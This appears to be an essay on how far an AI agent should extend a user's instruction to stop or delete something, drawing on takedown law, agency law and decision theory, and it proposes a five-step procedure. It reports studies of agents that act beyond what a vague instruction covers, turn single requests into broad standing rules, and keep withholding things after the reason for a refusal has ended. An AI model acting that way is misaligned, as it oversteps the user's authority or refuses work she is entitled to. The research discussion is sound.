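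*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tests whether models keep following a user's constraints and update stored facts over very long conversations. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines how far a permission extends. Each of its tasks has a list of forbidden actions, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions by approving what is in scope and refusing the rest. Neither paper tests how much of an earlier permission remains after the user withdraws part of it.

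A direct test would begin with an ambiguous withdrawal, such as "stop sending those to Ana", and then give the agent several chances to share something with her. It could email Ana the figures from another account, post them in a channel she reads, send her a different report or let Friday's scheduled task run. The scorer would have to count both the actions the agent wrongly continued and the harmless ones it wrongly abandoned. People would have to agree on what the user meant before some of these actions could be scored.

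## How far an AI agent should extend a withdrawal request

When a user tells an AI agent "stop sending those to Ana", the agent must decide how far the instruction extends, much as a platform must with a removal request. No published work seems to apply takedown law to such instructions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) comes closest, but it is about who should have the power to halt an AI system and on what evidence. The procedure proposed below is therefore inferred from the legal cases and from experiments on agents, and it is untested.

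### The removal rules compared

| Rule | Who asks | What they must specify | Scope | Future recurrences | Safeguards | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notice | Copyright owner | The work and the location of the copy | Named item | Need a new notice | Sworn statement of authority, counter-notice | The owner for missed copies, the uploader for wrong removals |
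| Take It Down Act | Person shown | The image, with enough detail to find it | Named item and known identical copies | Not expressly covered | Good-faith statement, but no counter-notice | The uploader of a lawful image |
| German copyright rule for hosts | Copyright owner | One clear infringement | The same work, from any user | Covered, with no stated end | Only reasonable checks, no penalty without fault | The host, and users who lose lawful copies |
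| EU defamation ruling of 2019 | Person defamed, through a court | The statement and the elements that identify it | Identical and equivalent content | Covered if the order includes them | A judge rules first | People who quote the statement to report or criticise it |
| Article 17 | Copyright owner | Information that identifies the work | Matching uploads, unless they may be lawful | Covered, even before the first upload | Complaints procedure with human review | Often the uploader, but in Germany the owner bears the delay for short extracts |
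| Munich ruling on AI answers | Company defamed, through a court | The false claims | The same claims, probably in any wording | Covered | A judge rules first | The AI provider if the claims return |
| "STOP" reply to a text | Recipient | A keyword, or another method the company designates | One category of informational message, or all automated marketing | Covered | The company must disclose how to opt out | The recipient, who may have to opt out again |
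| EU objection to marketing | Recipient | Only the objection | All direct marketing by that company | Covered, with no expiry | The company must tell people about the right | The company if it misclassifies a message |

Duties tend to be wider where a company can recognise further instances without a new judgement. German judges let one notice cover a whole film because a renamed copy is still the same work. They narrowed the duty in *Manhattan Bridge*, where another person might have had a licence for the same photograph. The EU Court of Justice extended defamation orders to reworded posts, but only if the host does not have to assess them independently. In the United States, one "STOP" can end all of a company's automated marketing because marketing always needs consent.

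A platform's duty to search for material is not always broader when the search takes less judgement. Software can easily find identical copies of a song, yet an American copyright notice usually covers only the address it names. The *Russmedia* ruling requires a marketplace to identify sensitive advertisements before anyone complains, even though this takes a good deal of judgement.

The American exception makes practical sense because an identical copy may be licensed. A company therefore has to know both that the item is the same and that the reason for removing it still applies, and so does an agent. A hash can prove that two of a user's files are identical, but not that she wants both removed, since one may be her backup.

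### An agent serves the person who asks

A platform that receives a notice from a stranger has to weigh it against the rights of an uploader who is not there to answer, which is why a copyright owner must identify the work and swear that she is authorized to act. An agent works for the person making the request and can ask them about anything unclear. That person needs no legal reason to delete their own photograph, so overblocking is much less of a concern when everything affected belongs to them.

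The relationship also changes how literally an agent should take the request. Perez recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a court blocked the US government's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and the government withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect. The trial judge found the government in contempt, but an appeal court reversed the finding because the injunction covered only the measure it named. A narrow reading protects a party who faces punishment and needs to know exactly what the order forbids. An agent doesn't need that protection. If it stopped emailing the figures to Ana and texted them to her instead, the user would rightly think it had disobeyed.

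American courts have not settled how far even an adversary in a lawsuit may rely on the literal wording of a court order. In *Epic v. Apple*, a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, and Apple then charged a commission on purchases made through those links. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that Apple was in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct at issue.

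The same legal worries apply when an agent's action affects other people. Suppose a user says "delete that" about a shared document that two colleagues have been working on. The colleagues are in the position of an uploader whose material is removed at someone else's request. The agent should check whether the user is entitled to delete the document for everyone, and should at least keep a recoverable version until the colleagues have had a chance to object. Similarly, a customer who tells a company's agent to stop sending reminders can withdraw only her own consent.

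The agent cannot delete some copies itself, such as an email in Ana's inbox. It can ask Ana to delete the email, much as the German newspaper *Bild* had to ask other websites to remove copies of its false report.

Material derived from the deleted item is harder to classify. The photo app Everalbum had used its customers' pictures without proper consent to train a face-recognition model. As Perez explains, an order to destroy only the pictures would have left the company with the model it had collected them to build. The Federal Trade Commission therefore ordered Everalbum to delete the model too. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes a medical letter at its user's request should also delete its own summary of the letter. An insurance claim the user wrote using the letter serves a separate purpose, so the agent should leave it in place unless she says otherwise.

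### Agency law as a rival precedent

Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, is in some ways a closer precedent than takedown law, which developed for disputes between strangers. The rules quoted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) require an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions and act only within the authority the principal has given.

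Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), a teaching text, reproduces the rule for unclear instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, adds in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that the agent must consider what the principal would want when the agent acts, which may differ from what she wanted when she gave the instruction.

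On this approach, the scope of "stop sending those to Ana" depends largely on why the user said it. If Ana has complained about too many emails, the user probably wants to stop only the emails. If Ana has left to work for a competitor, a reasonable assistant would stop sending her any confidential document by any route. Under takedown law, by contrast, a host that receives a valid copyright notice does not need to know why the owner objects.

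Agency law also limits how much an agent can read into a general instruction. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a Nebraska case, Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, with her permission. When she entered a nursing home, he signed her admission papers and an optional arbitration agreement. The court held that his authority covered the papers the home required but not the arbitration agreement, which would have given up her right to go to court. An AI agent with permission to delete one file should be similarly cautious about deleting related files, because those deletions are optional and the user may lose something she cannot get back.

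The rules on ending an agent's authority fit withdrawal requests particularly well. A principal can revoke that authority at any time, even if they had agreed otherwise, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. A withdrawal can therefore cover more than it states. After "stop sending those to Ana", the agent has no authority to send the Friday email, and it has reason to doubt that it may still post the same figures in a channel Ana reads.

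If an AI agent is unsure how far a withdrawal request extends, that doubt justifies holding back but not deleting anything, because deletion is a new act that requires its own authority. Agency law therefore supports reading "stop" broadly, since it withdraws authority, and "delete that" narrowly, since it grants authority.

Telling only the agent that its authority has ended may not be enough, because other people may still believe that it acts for the user. The American Law Institute calls this apparent authority, and it lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents. A user who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a supplier who deals with it in good faith and does not know that she has revoked its authority. So if she says "stop ordering from them", the agent should cancel its scheduled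 orders and tell the supplier. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's access to an account should also disable its login credentials and stop any pending automated actions.

The comparison with human agents has limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to pay for the damage, but that threat does not deter a program. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) nevertheless expects AI agents to need similar rules of interpretation, because their instructions will inevitably be incomplete. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise values the law's method for deciding whether an act was authorised when the principal never mentioned it.

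Agency law is a better guide than takedown law to what the user meant, but takedown law is more useful for deciding which items count as the same and how to treat other people's material, because courts have considered those questions for two decades.

### Requests to refrain and requests to destroy

If an agent interprets "don't do that again" too broadly, the user may be annoyed by how much it stops doing, but she can usually tell it to resume. Interpreting "delete that" too broadly is riskier because she may lose files for good.

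An agent can often reduce this difference by moving files to a recoverable folder for a few weeks before deleting them. It should tell the user it has done this, because a hidden copy defeats the purpose if she wants a file gone for privacy.

Stopping is not always safe either. Perez describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where the lead locomotive of a parked freight train caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, but that left nothing to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died in the derailment, fire and explosions. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. In that case, "stop" should mean bringing the work to the nearest safe point and starting nothing new.

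### A procedure for withdrawal requests

An agent could handle "stop sending those to Ana" in five steps:

1. **Act at once on what the user named.** The agent cancels the Friday email and halts any draft that another agent is preparing. It does this before asking anything.
2. **Include identical copies.** If a second account also sends Ana the same file, the agent stops that too. When the request is to delete, it includes duplicates under the user's control but leaves backups and other people's copies.
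3. **Include equivalents only where no new judgement is needed.** The same figures as a PDF, or sent to Ana's other address, plainly fall within the request.
4. **Otherwise, ask.** The agent cannot tell whether the user also objects to a different report, or to a post in a channel that Ana and ten other people read. It holds these back while it waits, unless the delay would itself cause harm.
5. **Report what the request covered.** The agent lists what it stopped and what it left running, so that the user can correct it.

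The third step adapts the Court of Justice's limit on independent assessment. The fifth step matters because people rarely notice when something fails to happen. A user who knows the channel post is still scheduled can cancel it with one message.

A user may not answer when an agent asks how much a withdrawal request covers. Under the FCC's 2024 rules, a company that asked a customer which texts she wanted to stop had to treat silence as a refusal of them all. British railway rules from 1898, which Perez quotes, were similarly cautious. Railway staff put small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers of danger, and a driver who heard one and then saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal. An agent that gets no answer should keep any pause in place, but should never treat silence as permission to delete anything. Urgent messages that protect the user, such as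 fraud alerts, should continue.

Agents do not reliably ask when they should. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting a project's old branches. They worded each task in 32 ways, some of which left the target unclear, and turned off confirmation prompts. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6 per cent of the time with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

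The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would affect shared or live systems, acting in 64.0 per cent of runs compared with 65.5 per cent when the consequences were contained. The tests used fairly small models, and newer ones may do better. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask.

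Researchers testing the procedure would need to be careful about stating the permitted scope in the prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the agent then only has to match the text and no longer has to infer the boundary.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the user meant the wider scope. Doing too little costs 2, because she has to repeat herself and may suffer some harm in the meantime. Asking costs 0.5 and always produces the right answer. The numbers are invented, but they show how the cost of doing too much changes the decision:

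| | Deleting | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly going wide | 10 | 1 |
| Expected cost of going wide | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Expected cost of staying narrow | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Cost of asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best choice | Ask | Go wide without asking |

The agent is equally sure of the user's meaning in both columns. If it always followed the more likely meaning, it would delete too much three times in ten.

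More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the user meant the wider scope, $u$ the cost of doing too little and $o$ the cost of doing too much. Asking is best when it costs less than both alternatives:

$$\text{cost of asking} < \min\big(p\,u,\ (1-p)\,o\big)$$

With the values above, the agent should ask before deleting whenever $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.95, but before refraining only when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. In both cases, it should apply the wider reading without asking when $p$ is above the range, and the narrow reading when $p$ is below it.

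*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar rule for AI agents in general. An agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In the example, the penalty is 0.5. An answer improves the decision by 1.4 before a deletion, so the agent asks, but by only 0.3 before refraining, so it doesn't.

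Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks involved withdrawing an instruction, but one experiment varied the stakes by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

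The rule depends on the agent's estimate of $p$. If the agent estimates 0.97 when the true value is 0.7, it will calculate an expected loss of only 0.3 from the wide deletion and go ahead, although the true expected loss is 3. Designers could therefore require the agent to ask the user before any large permanent deletion beyond what the user named, however confident the agent is.

### Objections to the procedure

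**The agent will ask too many questions.** People stop reading requests that arrive constantly. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those prompts may have deserved approval, but a user who approves everything by habit does not give the correct answer assumed in the example.

How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else the user is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled one person who supervises several agents, so that a question from one agent can delay the answer to another. They proved that no policy that considers each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating questions reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules. In their model, an agent can also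 search existing records and withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

An agent could do the same with a withdrawal request. Ana's last message may explain why the user wants the emails to stop. If the user is busy and the penalty for asking a question is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the best choice in the deletion example is to keep the scope narrow, which has a penalty of 1.4, and mention the remaining files in the report.

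**A withdrawal request may remain in force after the reason for it has ended.** Suppose the user stopped the emails because Ana was on leave. Six months later Ana is running the project, and the agent is still withholding figures she needs.

Agents tend to turn single requests into general rules. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents saved notes about it. When 599 notes were compared with the original instructions, 93 per cent were rated broader. The instructions gave permission, so this result does not show how often agents broaden a refusal.

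Another of their experiments is more relevant. Users who wanted the agent to report real errors described how they had suffered because earlier feedback had missed some, and they complained of being reassured instead of corrected. With notes from these conversations in memory, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly found flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, compared with about 1 per cent without the notes.

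Saving the user's exact words along with the situation helps, but it is not a complete solution. Liang and colleagues found that, on tasks with a single item to decide, two Claude models acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often when given the agents' own notes as when given the original transcripts. On tasks with a batch of decisions, the transcripts sometimes did as much harm as the notes. The agent therefore also has to consider whether the reason for a refusal still holds each time the refusal applies.

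A prompt can help coding agents notice some outdated instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the existing code in only 7.5 per cent of its choices and OpenAI's Codex CLI in 0.8 per cent. One extra sentence of instruction raised these figures to 94.4 and 88.3 per cent, and the agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. But the user's files may not show that Ana's job has changed. When a new request conflicts with the old refusal, the agent should therefore mention the refusal and let the user decide whether to lift it.

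**A language model can make judgements that filters cannot.** The Court of Justice limited what counts as equivalent content partly because it expected platforms to search with automated tools. An AI agent can read a report, recognise that it would give Ana the same figures, and stop sending it. It may therefore seem unnecessary to make the agent ask whether the withdrawal request covers that report.

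This objection is partly right, and the third step should expand as agents get better at predicting what their users want. But the agent is often uncertain about the user's wishes rather than the content. It may fully understand the channel post and still not know whether the user minds Ana reading it. A more capable model can guess better from her earlier messages, but if she has never said why she wants the emails to stop, it may have to ask.
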